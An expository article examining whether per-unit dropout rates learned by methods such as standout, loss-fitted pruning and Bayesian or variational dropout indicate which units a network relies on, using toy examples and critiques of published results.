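# Whether learned dropout rates show which internal features a neural network relies on

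## Dropout, learned drop rates and what it means to rely on a feature

Dropout randomly removes parts of a neural network on each training step. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced it to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit chance details of its training examples and then do badly on new ones. The original method gives every part of a layer the same chance of being removed. Later versions give each part its own chance and adjust it during or after training. These adjusted chances may show which parts the network needs, since it presumably needs a part that is almost never removed. Whether they do depends on how the method set the chances and on which of several meanings of "needs" is intended.

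### Units, layers and the training loss

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. It does this through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, often the rectified linear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. "Unit" can also refer to a larger component, such as an attention head, which language models use to move information between positions in a text.

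A network's weights start out random. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the right answers. For each weight, an algorithm calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

### One pass through a dropout layer

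Suppose a layer has four units with activations 2, 1, 3 and 0.5 on some input, and they feed a single output through the weights 1, 2, −1 and 4. Without dropout, the output is 2 + 2 − 3 + 2 = 3.

If the drop rate d, the probability of setting a unit to zero, is 0.25, the keep probability p = 1 − d is 0.75. For each unit, the computer draws a 1 with probability p and a 0 with probability d, and the four draws make up the mask z. If z = (1, 0, 1, 1), multiplying the activations by the mask gives 2, 0, 3 and 0.5, and the output becomes 2 + 0 − 3 + 2 = 1. The training algorithm computes the loss from this output and adjusts the weights. The weight leading out of the dropped unit did not affect the output, so it is not adjusted on this example. The computer draws a new mask for the next example.

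No activations are dropped at test time, so the layer's output is larger on average than it was in training. Averaged over all possible masks, the training output was p × 3 = 2.25, while the full layer gives 3. In *Dropout*, the longer journal account of the method, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) therefore multiply the outgoing weights by p after training, which brings the output back to 2.25. PyTorch's *Dropout*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, describes making the correction during training instead. The kept activations are divided by p, so our masked output would be 1.33 instead of 1, and the test-time network needs no change.

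The correction is exact in this example because the output is a weighted sum. With further nonlinear layers it is only an approximation, though apparently a good one. In *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) built networks with two hidden layers of ten units, small enough to run with all 2²⁰ possible masks. They compared the predictions averaged over all masks with those of the single rescaled network on seven classification tasks, using fifty networks for each task, and found no significant difference in error on any of them.

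The literature uses "dropout rate" for both d, the probability of dropping a unit, and p, the probability of retaining it. Hinton and colleagues mean the probability of dropping. Srivastava and colleagues, in an appendix entry headed "Dropout Rate", define p as the probability of retaining a unit, while PyTorch's p is the probability of zeroing one. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019) are inconsistent in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They write that the trained network's outputs are multiplied by the probability of omission, but their equation correctly uses one minus that probability. The confusion makes no difference at 0.5, which is probably why it survives. But someone who took the 0.8 that Srivastava and colleagues recommend for input layers as a drop rate would drop four inputs in five, and someone who made the same mistake with learned rates would reverse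 any ranking based on them.

### Why drop units at all

Hinton and colleagues wanted dropout to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit is helpful only when several specific other units are present. Srivastava and colleagues explain that ordinary training encourages this because it adjusts each weight given what all the other units are currently doing, so one unit can end up correcting another's mistakes. Units that depend on each other in this way may fit the training examples very well but fail on new ones. Because dropout can remove any unit on any training step, each unit has to be useful alongside many different sets of other units. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, arguing that ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot in which fifty people must all play their parts.

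Early results with dropout were good. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published result for a plain network without special tricks was 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues reached about 130 by dropping half the hidden units and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights, and about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the pixels.

It is harder to say whether reduced co-adaptation explains the gain. The main direct evidence from Srivastava and colleagues is visual. They trained two networks with 256 hidden units to reproduce digit images, one with dropout and one without, and displayed what each unit responded to. The networks had similar reconstruction errors, but the units trained with dropout seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots, while most of those trained without it showed no recognizable pattern. This suggests that dropout reduces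 co-adaptation, but a unit that looks meaningful may still depend on other units.

Another explanation is that dropout trains a huge collection of smaller networks and averages them. Warde-Farley and colleagues tested this by training 360 separate networks, each with one fixed mask, and averaging their predictions. The ensemble had an error rate of 1.66% on MNIST, against 1.06% for the best single network trained with dropout, so sharing weights between the sub-networks seems to matter. They acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair, since they had tuned the settings for dropout and 360 is a tiny fraction of the possible masks.

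Srivastava and colleagues argue that keeping many copies of each unit is a poor way for a network to withstand dropout, just as repeating a message many times is a wasteful way to send it over a noisy line. Their argument is about efficiency, so it doesn't rule out partial copies.

### From one rate to a rate for each unit

The four units in the example can each have a different drop rate. Hinton and colleagues mentioned that adapting each unit's rate separately was possible and helped slightly. Ba and Frey, in *Adaptive dropout for training deep neural networks*, gave two reasons for using separate rates. A unit that can confidently detect an important feature by itself should not be dropped half the time. And if several units are highly correlated, a single unit with a lower drop rate could replace them and free the others for other uses. Their method, standout, computes the rates from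 the input while the network trains. Other methods fit rates to a frozen network, one whose training is over and whose weights stay fixed.

Dropping something the network needs raises the loss, so fitting the drop rates to lower the loss should reduce them for whatever the network needs. A low learned rate therefore seems to show that the network relies on a feature. *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* (2017) uses this inference to rank input variables, giving higher ranks to those with lower fitted rates. Ba and Frey come close to the same inference when they describe standout as learning that some units are important for a class and tending to keep those.

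If training minimised only the loss on the training examples, most drop rates would drift towards zero, because dropping a unit seldom improves the fit. A method therefore needs some opposing pressure, such as a fixed penalty for every unit kept. A low rate then shows only that keeping the unit reduced the loss by enough to outweigh that pressure.

Drop rates can also rise with a neuron's importance. *Excitation Dropout* (2018) estimates how much each neuron contributes to recognising the class of each training image, then drops the strongest contributors more often. The method sets these rates by a rule rather than learning them, but anyone who assumed that low rates mark important neurons would rank the neurons in reverse. *Neuroplasticity in Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Milling and Schuller, 2025) gets the order wrong, describing the method as giving higher drop rates to the neurons that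 contribute least.

### What "relies on" can mean

A second toy layer shows how many things the learned rates could be tracking, if they track anything about the network. It has four units, A, B, C and D, each with activation 1 when present. The next layer adds 6 to the output if at least one of A and B is present, and adds 4 if C and D are both present. Rectified linear units can compute both rules. With all four units present, the output is 10.

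| | A (and likewise B) | C (and likewise D) |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost when this unit alone goes | 0 | 4 |
| Output when only this unit stays | 6 | 0 |
| Average contribution, other units kept half the time | 3 | 2 |
| Average contribution, other units kept three quarters of the time | 1.5 | 3 |

Ablation means removing a unit from a trained network and measuring the change. Ablating one unit at a time shows that the network relies on C and D but not at all on A or B, because when either A or B is removed, the other compensates. The size of the change also depends on what replaces the unit. Dropout always uses zero, while other procedures use the unit's average activation.

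Ranking the units by what each can do with little or no help reverses the order. A by itself is enough for 6 of the 10 points, while C by itself earns none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, makes a similar distinction between two kinds of experiment. In one, the researcher erases some information from the activations and checks what the model can no longer do. In the other, called activation patching, the researcher copies part of the activations from a run on one input into a run on a different input. If the output shifts to match the first input, the copied part was sufficient to produce the behaviour.

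A third measure averages a unit's contribution over many sets of other units. If every other unit stays with probability p, A contributes 6(1 − p) on average, because it matters only when B is absent, and C contributes 4p, because it matters only when D is present. The two are equal at p = 0.6. A ranks higher when p is below 0.6 and C ranks higher when p is above it, even though the network is the same. A unit's average contribution therefore means little unless we know which sets were averaged over.

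This measure is the closest to dropout. Hinton and colleagues proposed a per-unit adjustment that compares average performance on held-out data with the average when the unit is present. If both averages are over independent random masks, the gap between them is exactly the drop rate d times the unit's average contribution.

In a much weaker sense, a network relies on any information that is present in its activations. For example, the toy layer could have a fifth unit, E, whose activation follows the thickness of the pen stroke but whose outgoing weights are all zero. We could read stroke thickness from E, but removing E would not change the network's output.

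Researchers look for information of this kind with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses probes to recover how deeply nested a string of brackets is at each step, and states that probes test what a model represents, regardless of whether the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tries to test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring the effect on the model's main task. It found properties that a probe could extract even though the task did not need them.

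### Reliance and usefulness

All of these measures describe how an existing network uses a feature, which is different from how useful the feature is for the task. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) illustrates the difference with 300 simulated data points described by two variables. Several classifiers fit the points well, but one relies on the first variable about as little as a good model can, and another relies on it about as much as a good model can. Since each classifier's reliance describes only that classifier, learning how useful the variable is for the task would require retraining without it or looking across the whole range of good models.

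A network can rely on a feature that makes it less accurate. If the sevens in a digit classifier's training set were scanned through smudged glass, the classifier may rely heavily on smudges. Removing that signal would change its outputs a great deal and make it more accurate on clean images. So relying on a feature means that removing it changes the network's output, which only sometimes lowers accuracy.

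### How units share the work

A and B in the toy layer are redundant. They carry the same usable information, so losing one does little harm while the other remains. Similarly, losing the spare house key at a neighbour's matters little while you have your own, but once your own is gone, you need the spare to get in.

In co-adaptation, a unit learns to correct the errors of one particular neighbour. Similarly, someone whose kitchen clock runs ten minutes slow learns to add ten minutes, and will get the wrong time if they do the same with an accurate clock.

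An interaction is a property of the output, part of which depends on several things jointly and cannot be written as a sum of separate effects. For example, if a staircase light has a switch at each end, the position of one switch doesn't tell you whether the light is on. This interaction is of order 2 because it involves two switches, and an effect that needs k units together is of order k. C and D interact, and because neither does anything without the other, they also meet the definition of co-adaptation. A and B interact too, because their joint effect is 6 rather than 12, but each is useful alone.

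The last arrangement separates units from features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a loop at the top of a digit. Hinton and colleagues call their hidden units "feature detectors", which assumes one feature per unit, while *Dropout Feature Ranking* uses "feature" to mean an input variable. In a distributed representation, a feature is a direction across many units, meaning a particular pattern of activations, and no single unit represents it. Similarly, a screen makes orange from a lot of red light, about half as much green and no blue, and the same red and green lights also help to make yellow, brown and white.

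A drop rate attached to an attention head or a single neuron can only reflect the combined importance of everything that unit carries. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) faced the same limitation when it measured how much the language model GPT-2 relies on a given linguistic property. The study removed the 96 of GPT-2's 144 attention heads most essential to that property, recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text, and compared the result with removing 96 heads at random. The paper acknowledges that the chosen heads may also carry other information, so the property may not account for all of the difference.

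## Reading drop rates that were learned during training

Standout, Ba and Frey's method, attaches a second network to the one being trained. The second network computes a keep probability for each unit on each input, and the main network uses those probabilities to draw its masks. One version bases the probabilities on whether a unit helps, and the other on how strongly it responds.

### How standout sets its rates

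Each unit in the main network sums its inputs using weights w, giving z, and then applies the rectified linear function. The second network sums the same inputs using a matching set of weights, π, and applies the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) to turn the total into a keep probability. A total of 0 gives a keep probability of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. At test time, standout multiplies each activation by its keep probability for that input, so the rates remain part of what the trained network computes.

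If every π is zero, standout becomes ordinary dropout with a drop rate of 0.5. If only the constant terms can vary, each unit gets a single learned rate for all inputs, which would probably suit someone ranking units. Ba and Frey mention this option but report no experiments with it.

In the version with separate weights, each training step draws a mask, runs the main network and updates w. Then, for each hidden unit, the algorithm compares the likelihood (the probability the network gives to the training data) with the unit present and with it absent, leaving the other units as the mask set them. The target for the unit's keep probability is 1 if the likelihood is higher with the unit present, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm adjusts π to bring the keep probability closer to this target.

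This is a small ablation at every step, but it records only whether the unit helped or hurt, not by how much. If the second network can't tell the images apart, a unit that helps very slightly on 95 images in 100 ends up with a keep probability near 0.95, while a unit that helps enormously on 60 and does slight harm on the other 40 ends up near 0.6.

The toy layer with units A, B, C and D shows that units can have the same drop rate even when removing them has different effects. The layer gives 6 points if A or B is present and 4 if C and D both are. Suppose the likelihood rises with the output, the weights stay fixed, each unit has one rate for all inputs, ties give a target of 0, and every keep probability starts at 0.5. A helps only when B is absent and C helps only when D is present, each of which happens half the time. All four targets average 0.5, so on average the rates stay equal,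 although removing C from the full layer lowers the output by 4 points and removing A doesn't change it. If ties gave a target of 1 instead, all four keep probabilities would rise towards 1.

### Why the second network resembled the first

Ba and Frey tried standout on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, using MNIST digits. They displayed the weights leading into the hidden units and described those of the second network as nearly the same as those of the main network, apart from a change of scale and a shift. They gave no measure of how close the match was. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer could not tell what the pictures were supposed to show.

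A plausible reason for the resemblance is that whether a unit helps depends a lot on whether z is positive. When z is negative, a rectified linear unit outputs zero, so removing it changes nothing. When z is positive, the unit affects the output, and training has adjusted its outgoing weights so that the effect is usually helpful. The second network can therefore predict whether a unit helps by computing something close to z. If this explanation is right, even rates learned from ablations mostly reflect whether a unit was active.

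Training π separately was slow because computation grew with the square of the number of hidden units. Ba and Frey therefore tied the two sets of weights with the formula π = αw + β, choosing the scale α and the shift β by trying a range of values. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise digits from the autoencoder's hidden activations. It made 153 errors on the 10,000 test images with tied weights and 158 with separate weights. A difference of five errors could easily be chance, but the result suggests that anything the separate weights learned beyond a copy of w was of little use for classification.

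The paper's remaining experiments all use tied weights, so most of the evidence for standout concerns drop rates that were not fitted to the effect of removing a unit.

### What a tied rate measures

With tied weights, the keep probability is σ(αz + β), so it depends on the unit's input z but not on its outgoing weights. The table shows three units with α = 1 and β = 0, the values that worked best on MNIST. The last column shows what each unit adds to the output at test time, which is its activation times its keep probability times its outgoing weight.

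| Input sum z | Keep probability | Outgoing weight | Output lost when the unit goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 10 | 3.1 |

The top two units have the same rate, but one of them does nothing. The unit with the highest drop rate matters most.

Rescaling a unit also shows the problem. In an ordinary network with rectified linear units, multiplying one unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes neither the network's output for any input nor the effect of removing the unit. But if z was 2, it is now 20, and the formula raises the keep probability from 0.88 to almost exactly 1.

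One reviewer suggested a simpler description of tied standout, as a rectified linear function with random noise near the point where it bends. Later work supports the idea that drop rates can act as part of a unit's response. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) give different drop rates to different ranges of z, using the same rates for every unit. If positive values are never dropped and negative values always are, the result is exactly the rectified linear function. Under such a scheme, a unit's average drop rate reflects how often its input sum falls in each range and does not measure how much the rest of the network uses the unit.

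The noise seems to matter for training. Ba and Frey trained an autoencoder that always multiplied each activation by its keep probability instead of sampling a dropout mask, and it performed quite poorly. So standout does more than change each unit's response curve, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the units with low drop rates are the ones the network needs.

*Improved Dropout for Shallow and Deep Learning* (Li, Gong and Yang, 2016) sets rates from the size of activations more directly. For each small batch of training examples, the method calculates the root mean square of each unit's activation, a measure of its typical size. It then chooses which units to keep by repeated random draws, in which a unit's chance is proportional to this number. A unit with a typical activation of 3 is three times as likely to be picked on each draw as one with a typical activation of 1. If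 the activations are first rescaled to mean zero and the same variance, every unit has the same chance.

Li, Gong and Yang derived the chances by minimising an upper bound on part of a linear model's expected error. Their supplement gives a tighter bound, and minimising it makes each chance proportional to the unit's typical activation times the size of its outgoing weight. This rule comes closer to measuring reliance, because in a linear model that product is the typical size of what the unit adds to the output, and the rescaling trick leaves it unchanged. They set the rule aside because it needs the weights of the best model, which no one knows before training.

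Some recent pruning work does account for a unit's effect on the output. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) scores each unit by combining its activation with how sensitive the model's collision prediction is to that activation, so an active unit with no influence gets a low score. It is still an open question whether activations alone could be enough. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) notes that some sets of units preserve a network's function much better than others, and that it is unclear whether the hidden layer's statistics can reveal which.

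### Units kept for one digit

Ba and Frey illustrate their claim about units that are important for one class with units that are likely to be kept for one digit and dropped for the others. But if the second network is close to a copy of the first, such a unit is mainly one that responds strongly to that digit. Some of the units shown come from an autoencoder, which has no output for digit classes, so they could at most be important for reconstructing the digit.

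Several studies have removed units like these from image classifiers. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) measures a unit's class selectivity as the difference between its average activation on the class that activates it most and its average on all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1. The study found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy fell when the unit was removed. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, and finds that selectivity predicts a unit's importance for particular classes reasonably well.

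The relationship still seems loose. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review, reports a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any single class after ablating the unit, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), earlier work also found that the class whose accuracy fell was not always the one the unit responded to. Ba and Frey report no ablations of the units they display, so the claim that those units are important for their digits remains untested.

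### Whether better accuracy supports the reading

Ba and Frey found that standout could match dropout with about half as many hidden units on NORB, a set of paired photographs of objects such as trucks and animals. They attribute this to standout keeping highly useful units more often and dropping only the less effective ones.

But standout also drops fewer units. The best settings on NORB were α = 1 and β = 1, which give a unit with z = 0 a keep probability of 0.73 and a unit with z = 2 a keep probability of 0.95. In Ba and Frey's results, the error rate was 10.1% with half the hidden units dropped at random, 8.9% with 22% dropped at random, and 7.3% with standout. So more than two fifths of standout's improvement over ordinary dropout could come from dropping fewer units. The rest may come from choosing units by their activation, which isn't the same as choosing them by usefulness.

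The improvement also depended on how the networks were trained. The results in the paper come from networks that first learned to reproduce images and then learned to classify them. In their reply to the reviewers, Ba and Frey gave results for networks trained only to classify. On MNIST, the error rate was 1.17% with standout and 1.14% with dropout. On NORB, it was 13.86% with standout and 14.14% with dropout. Both differences were smaller than the reported spreads.

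A method can also do well with the opposite rule. *Excitation Dropout* drops the strongest contributors most often, and it was more accurate than standout on all four image and video datasets tested, for example 81.94% against 76.82% on CIFAR-10. These results come from the paper that introduced the method, so the size of the gap may not be reliable. Still, if dropping strong contributors can improve accuracy, then better accuracy is no evidence that the units with low drop rates are the important ones.

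### Adaptive dropout as a sparsity penalty

Many adaptive methods leave a network sparse, with most of its weights or activations at or near zero. LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2021) explain why in *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin*. Their proof is for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs and the loss is half the average squared error.

Suppose each input has the same mean square, and dropout divides the kept inputs by p. Random masks make predictions noisier, which adds ½(1/p − 1)w² to the average loss for each weight w. This is 0.5w² when p = 0.5, but only about 0.06w² when p = 0.9. Training can reduce the extra loss by shrinking the weight, so dropout pulls each weight towards zero with strength (1/p − 1)|w|.

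When the keep probability p is fixed, the pull on small weights is weak, and they rarely reach zero. But p can instead rise with the size of the weight, using the rule p = |w|/(|w| + 1), so that p is 0.75 for a weight of 3 and 0.25 for a weight of ⅓. The formula then gives a pull of exactly 1 on every weight. The lasso, a standard method that adds the sum of the weights' sizes to the loss, also applies a constant pull, which sets many small weights to zero.

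LeJeune and colleagues prove a similar result for any keep probability that rises smoothly with the size of the weight. Adaptive dropout is then equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty that favours sparse solutions. They call the effect "rich get richer" because large weights get high keep probabilities, which lets them grow further, while small weights are held back. In this setting, the keep probability adds no information beyond the size of the weight, so ranking weights by either gives the same order.

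For linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of equal size, that ranking is a good one because removing an input with a larger weight increases the error more. The ranking is less reliable when the size of a weight or activation is a poor guide to its effect.

LeJeune and colleagues apply their analysis to tied standout in a network with one hidden layer. There, the penalty applies to the activations, and its pull on an active unit is v²ze⁻ᶻ, where v is the outgoing weight. If v = 1, the pull is 0.37 at z = 1 but only 0.03 at z = 5, so the penalty has little effect on strongly active units. If v = 0, the pull is zero, so a unit that is active but has no effect on the output can stay active and keep its low drop rate.

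The equivalence is exact only for linear regression. To see whether it carries over to deeper networks, LeJeune and colleagues tested a Bayesian form of adaptive dropout on a small digit classifier. Training with a similar penalty but no random masks produced much the same mix of sparsity and accuracy. This suggests that the penalty caused the sparsity and the noise contributed little.

### Rates that respond to the loss

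Other methods fit the rates to the loss. *Adaptive Dropout for Pruning Conformers* (Kubo, Cai and Bacchiani, 2024) does this to shrink a speech recognition model. Each unit has one adjustable number b, and its keep probability is σ(b) for every input. The model draws masks of zeros and ones as usual. When calculating how to change b, the algorithm treats the jump from 0 to 1 as a smooth curve, so it can estimate whether raising b would lower the loss. This estimate depends partly on the unit's outgoing weights, because they affect how the unit changes the output.

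Kubo and colleagues keep the loss from switching every unit on by adding a penalty that pulls b towards a target. The target falls from 10 to −2 over 100,000 training steps, so the corresponding keep probability falls from nearly 1 to 0.12. After training, they delete every unit with b below −2 and keep the rest permanently on. Because the penalty ends up pulling b towards −2, b settles above −2 only in units where the loss pushed it up. Survival therefore shows mainly whether keeping the unit helped, as does the target in the separate version of standout.

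The pruned model was both smaller and slightly more accurate than a full model trained in the usual way.

| Model | Parameters | Word error rate, clean test set | Word error rate, other test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 111 million | 3.4% | 7.8% |
| Pruned with learned rates | 50.1 million | 3.2% | 7.7% |
| Seven blocks, designed by hand | 50.6 million | 3.9% | 9.3% |

This is good evidence that the surviving units are enough to perform the task, since Kubo and colleagues deleted the others all at once and did no further training. It is weaker evidence about the ranking, because they did not report the same model's error before the deletion or compare their choice of units with a random choice of the same size. A test of which units survive also cannot show whether a survivor with a keep probability of 0.9 matters more than one with 0.5.

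The preprint *DynamicGate-MLP* (Choi, 2026) gives each unit a keep probability, which is either learned directly or computed from the input by a small extra network. Training adds a penalty on the average keep probability. When the finished network runs, it switches off any unit whose keep probability for that input is below a threshold. A low value therefore means that the unit contributes nothing on that input, while a high value means only that the unit is on. Choi suggests that units with low average use could be candidates for permanent removal, but evaluates the method by its accuracy and by estimates of the computation saved.

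These methods all produce a number between 0 and 1 for each unit, but the numbers respond to different things.

| Method | What sets the rate | Does the unit's effect on the output matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Standout, separate weights | Whether the likelihood is higher with the unit present | Yes, but only its sign |
| Standout, tied weights | The unit's input sum | No |
| Li, Gong and Yang | The typical size of the unit's activation | No |
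| *Excitation Dropout* | The unit's estimated contribution to the correct class | Yes, but strong contributors have high drop rates |
| Kubo and colleagues | The loss, against a falling target | Yes |
| Choi | The loss, against a charge for use | Yes |

### How the rates shape the network

Even drop rates that respond to the loss are harder to interpret if the weights are trained at the same time. A unit's weights get no update while it is dropped, so a unit with a keep probability of 0.9 gets about three times as many updates as one with a keep probability of 0.3. If two units start out interchangeable and one happens to get a slightly lower drop rate, that unit gets more training, which can make it more useful and so lower its drop rate further.

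By the end of training, the network may depend on the unit with the lower drop rate, and removing that unit would confirm this. But the drop rate helped to create the dependence, and with a different random start the other unit might have ended up with the lower rate. A low rate can therefore identify a unit that the finished network relies on and still be a poor guide to how a network trained without adaptive dropout would use its units.

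Each block of the speech model contains two feed-forward modules, which process one moment of the recording at a time. In the first block, only 7% of the units in the first of these modules survived pruning. Kubo and colleagues also trained a model without the first feed-forward module in any block. It had 75.5 million parameters, about 50% more than the pruned model, but its error rate on the other test set was 8.9%, compared with 7.7% for the pruned model. This is only a rough test of whether the first block's module was needed, because it removed a module from every block. Kubo and colleagues take the result as a sign that starting with a large model and pruning it works better than starting with a smaller one. If they are right, the deleted units may have been useful early in training, even though the finished model could do without them.

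The same issue arises when the masks apply to input variables. *Hide&Seek* (2026) trains one network to produce a mask over the inputs and another to make predictions from the partly masked inputs. It treats each input's mask value as a measure of that input's importance. Because the two networks train together, the values describe a predictor that has adapted to the masks, and they may not apply to an already trained predictor.

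A unit's importance can also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective units did more damage in early epochs (passes through the training data) than in later ones. A drop rate that adjusts slowly could still partly reflect the unit's earlier importance.

The rates may also still be changing when the network performs best. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) trained a model to predict the results of car crash simulations, with 18 learned drop rates, each covering a whole location in the network. All started at 0.05. Some rose towards 0.5 early on, while others changed at different speeds. The model did best on validation data at epoch 30, but the rates kept changing after that. Ranking the 18 locations by drop rate at epoch 30 might therefore give a different order from ranking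 them later.

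## Reading the rates of Bayesian dropout

Kubo and colleagues and Choi each had to choose a penalty to stop their learned drop rates from drifting towards zero. Bayesian dropout instead uses probability theory to counter this drift. It treats the mask as an unknown and uses the training data to work out which masks are plausible. In principle, a unit's keep probability can then be read as an approximation of the probability that the unit belongs in the network, given the data. This probability depends on how much the unit contributes, but also on the amount of data and the assumptions made beforehand.

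### Masks as unknowns

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which gives every possible mask a probability before any data come in. A simple prior keeps each unit with probability p₀, independently of the others. The data make some masks more plausible than others, and the updated probabilities are the posterior. A layer of 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks, so nobody can compute the posterior exactly. The method instead gives each unit its own keep probability and adjusts these until the resulting distribution over masks, q, is as close to the posterior as possible. It does this by maximising

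F = E_q[log p(D | z, w)] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is the expected log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the network, with weights w and mask z, gives to the training data D, averaged over masks drawn from q. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. If p₀ is 0.5, a unit with a keep probability of 0.9 adds 0.37 to the divergence, and one with a keep probability of 1 adds 0.69. Each training example contributes to the log-likelihood but not to the divergence, so the data outweigh the prior as the training set grows.

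Ordinary dropout never updates q. *Bayesian Dropout* (Herlau, Mørup and Schmidt, 2015) treats this as dropout's defining property, and points out that a standard Bayesian model would learn which weights to set to zero and would let the remaining weights co-adapt.

If the weights are fixed, maximising F gives a simple formula for one unit's best keep probability p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + N g.

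Here N is the number of training examples, and g is how much the unit's presence adds to the log-likelihood per example, averaged over the masks of the other units. The drop rate depends on N times g, shifted by the prior, rather than on g alone.

The table gives the drop rate for a unit in a frozen network when g = 0.01, which is about the gain from raising the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.505.

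| Training examples | Drop rate if p₀ = 0.5 | Drop rate if p₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.06 |

The network and the effect of removing the unit are the same in every cell. The drop rate changes because more data make it more certain that the unit helps.

A unit that contributes nothing stays at the prior's drop rate however much data there is, so a drop rate of 0.5 means the unit is useless if p₀ is 0.5 but useful if p₀ is 0.1. Large datasets can also hide differences between useful units, because their drop rates become small enough to print as zero. With 2,000 examples and p₀ = 0.5, the unit in the table has a drop rate of about two in a billion, and a unit that contributes ten times as much has an even lower one.

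### Maeda's 1,000 inputs

*A Bayesian Encourages Dropout* (Maeda, 2014) reports the clearest success for this approach. The task was to predict a label, 0 or 1, from 1,000 inputs. The first 100 were informative, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.1 when the label was 1 and −0.1 when it was 0. The other 900 were noise. All the inputs were independent given the label. One informative input alone would predict the label correctly 54% of the time, while the best combination of all 100 would be right about 84% of the time.

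Maeda used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. He used 2,000 samples for training, 1,000 for choosing settings such as step sizes, and 20,000 for testing. Each training step picked a sample, randomly chose which inputs to drop, and updated both the weights and the drop rates. On average, the updates lower an input's drop rate if the likelihood is higher with the input present, after accounting for the effect of the prior.

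The experiment compared four versions:

| Version | Learned drop rates | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | None | Baseline |
| Fixed drop rate of 0.5 | None | Very slightly higher than the baseline |
| One learned rate shared by all inputs | Fell to zero | Almost the same as the baseline |
| A separate learned rate for each input | Low only for the 100 informative inputs | Clearly higher, approaching the ideal |

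A drop rate shared by all 1,000 inputs can't show that the 900 noise inputs are dispensable, because the same rate applies to the other 100. Taken at face value, a rate of zero would mean that the model needs all 1,000.

The separate rates did find the right inputs, but this is about the easiest case possible. Because the model is linear, each input has its effect independently of the others. No input duplicates another, so none can replace a missing one. The informative inputs are also equally strong, so the experiment tests whether drop rates can separate useful inputs from useless ones, but not whether they can rank the useful ones. The size of the fitted weights might have separated the two groups as well, but Maeda does not report that comparison.

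The exact rates are also hard to interpret. Maeda defines the dropout rate as the probability of keeping an input but reports the results as probabilities of dropping one. The description of the experiment omits the prior and sets the weight on the divergence to 1/1,000, although it should be one over the number of samples, or 1/2,000. If the model's weights are fixed, the prior is even and the contribution g stays the same, doubling the divergence's weight would raise a drop rate of 0.02 to 0.125.

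### Noise on every weight

Another branch of Bayesian dropout replaces the zeros and ones with continuous noise. Srivastava and colleagues had found that multiplying activations by Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with mean 1 and variance α = d/(1 − d) worked as well as dropping them with probability d. A drop rate of 0.5 corresponds to α = 1, and a rate of 0.95 to α = 19.

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, showed how to learn α. They moved the noise from the activations to the weights, so that each weight has an average value θ and a noise variance σ² = αθ². They described versions with one α per layer, unit or weight, but capped α at 1 because training tended to get stuck at larger values.

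Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, removed the cap on α and gave every weight its own α. After training, they set a weight to zero if the natural logarithm of its α was above 3, which corresponds to a drop rate of about 0.95. At that threshold, the noise is typically about 4.5 times as large as the weight. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the pruned network kept one in 48 of its weights and had the same error rate as the original, 7.3%. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers kept one in 68 of its weights, and its error rate rose from 1.64% to 1.92%.

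*Variational Dropout Sparsification for Particle Identification speed-up* (2020), which applies the method to particle physics, concludes that a weight with a higher drop rate is less important. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a more limited use, in which the weights with the highest rates are candidates for removal. The pruning results support this use well, since Molchanov and colleagues removed the noisiest weights together and usually didn't need to retrain. But the network had already learned to work with heavy noise on those weights, so the success is little evidence that the rates rank the remaining weights by importance.

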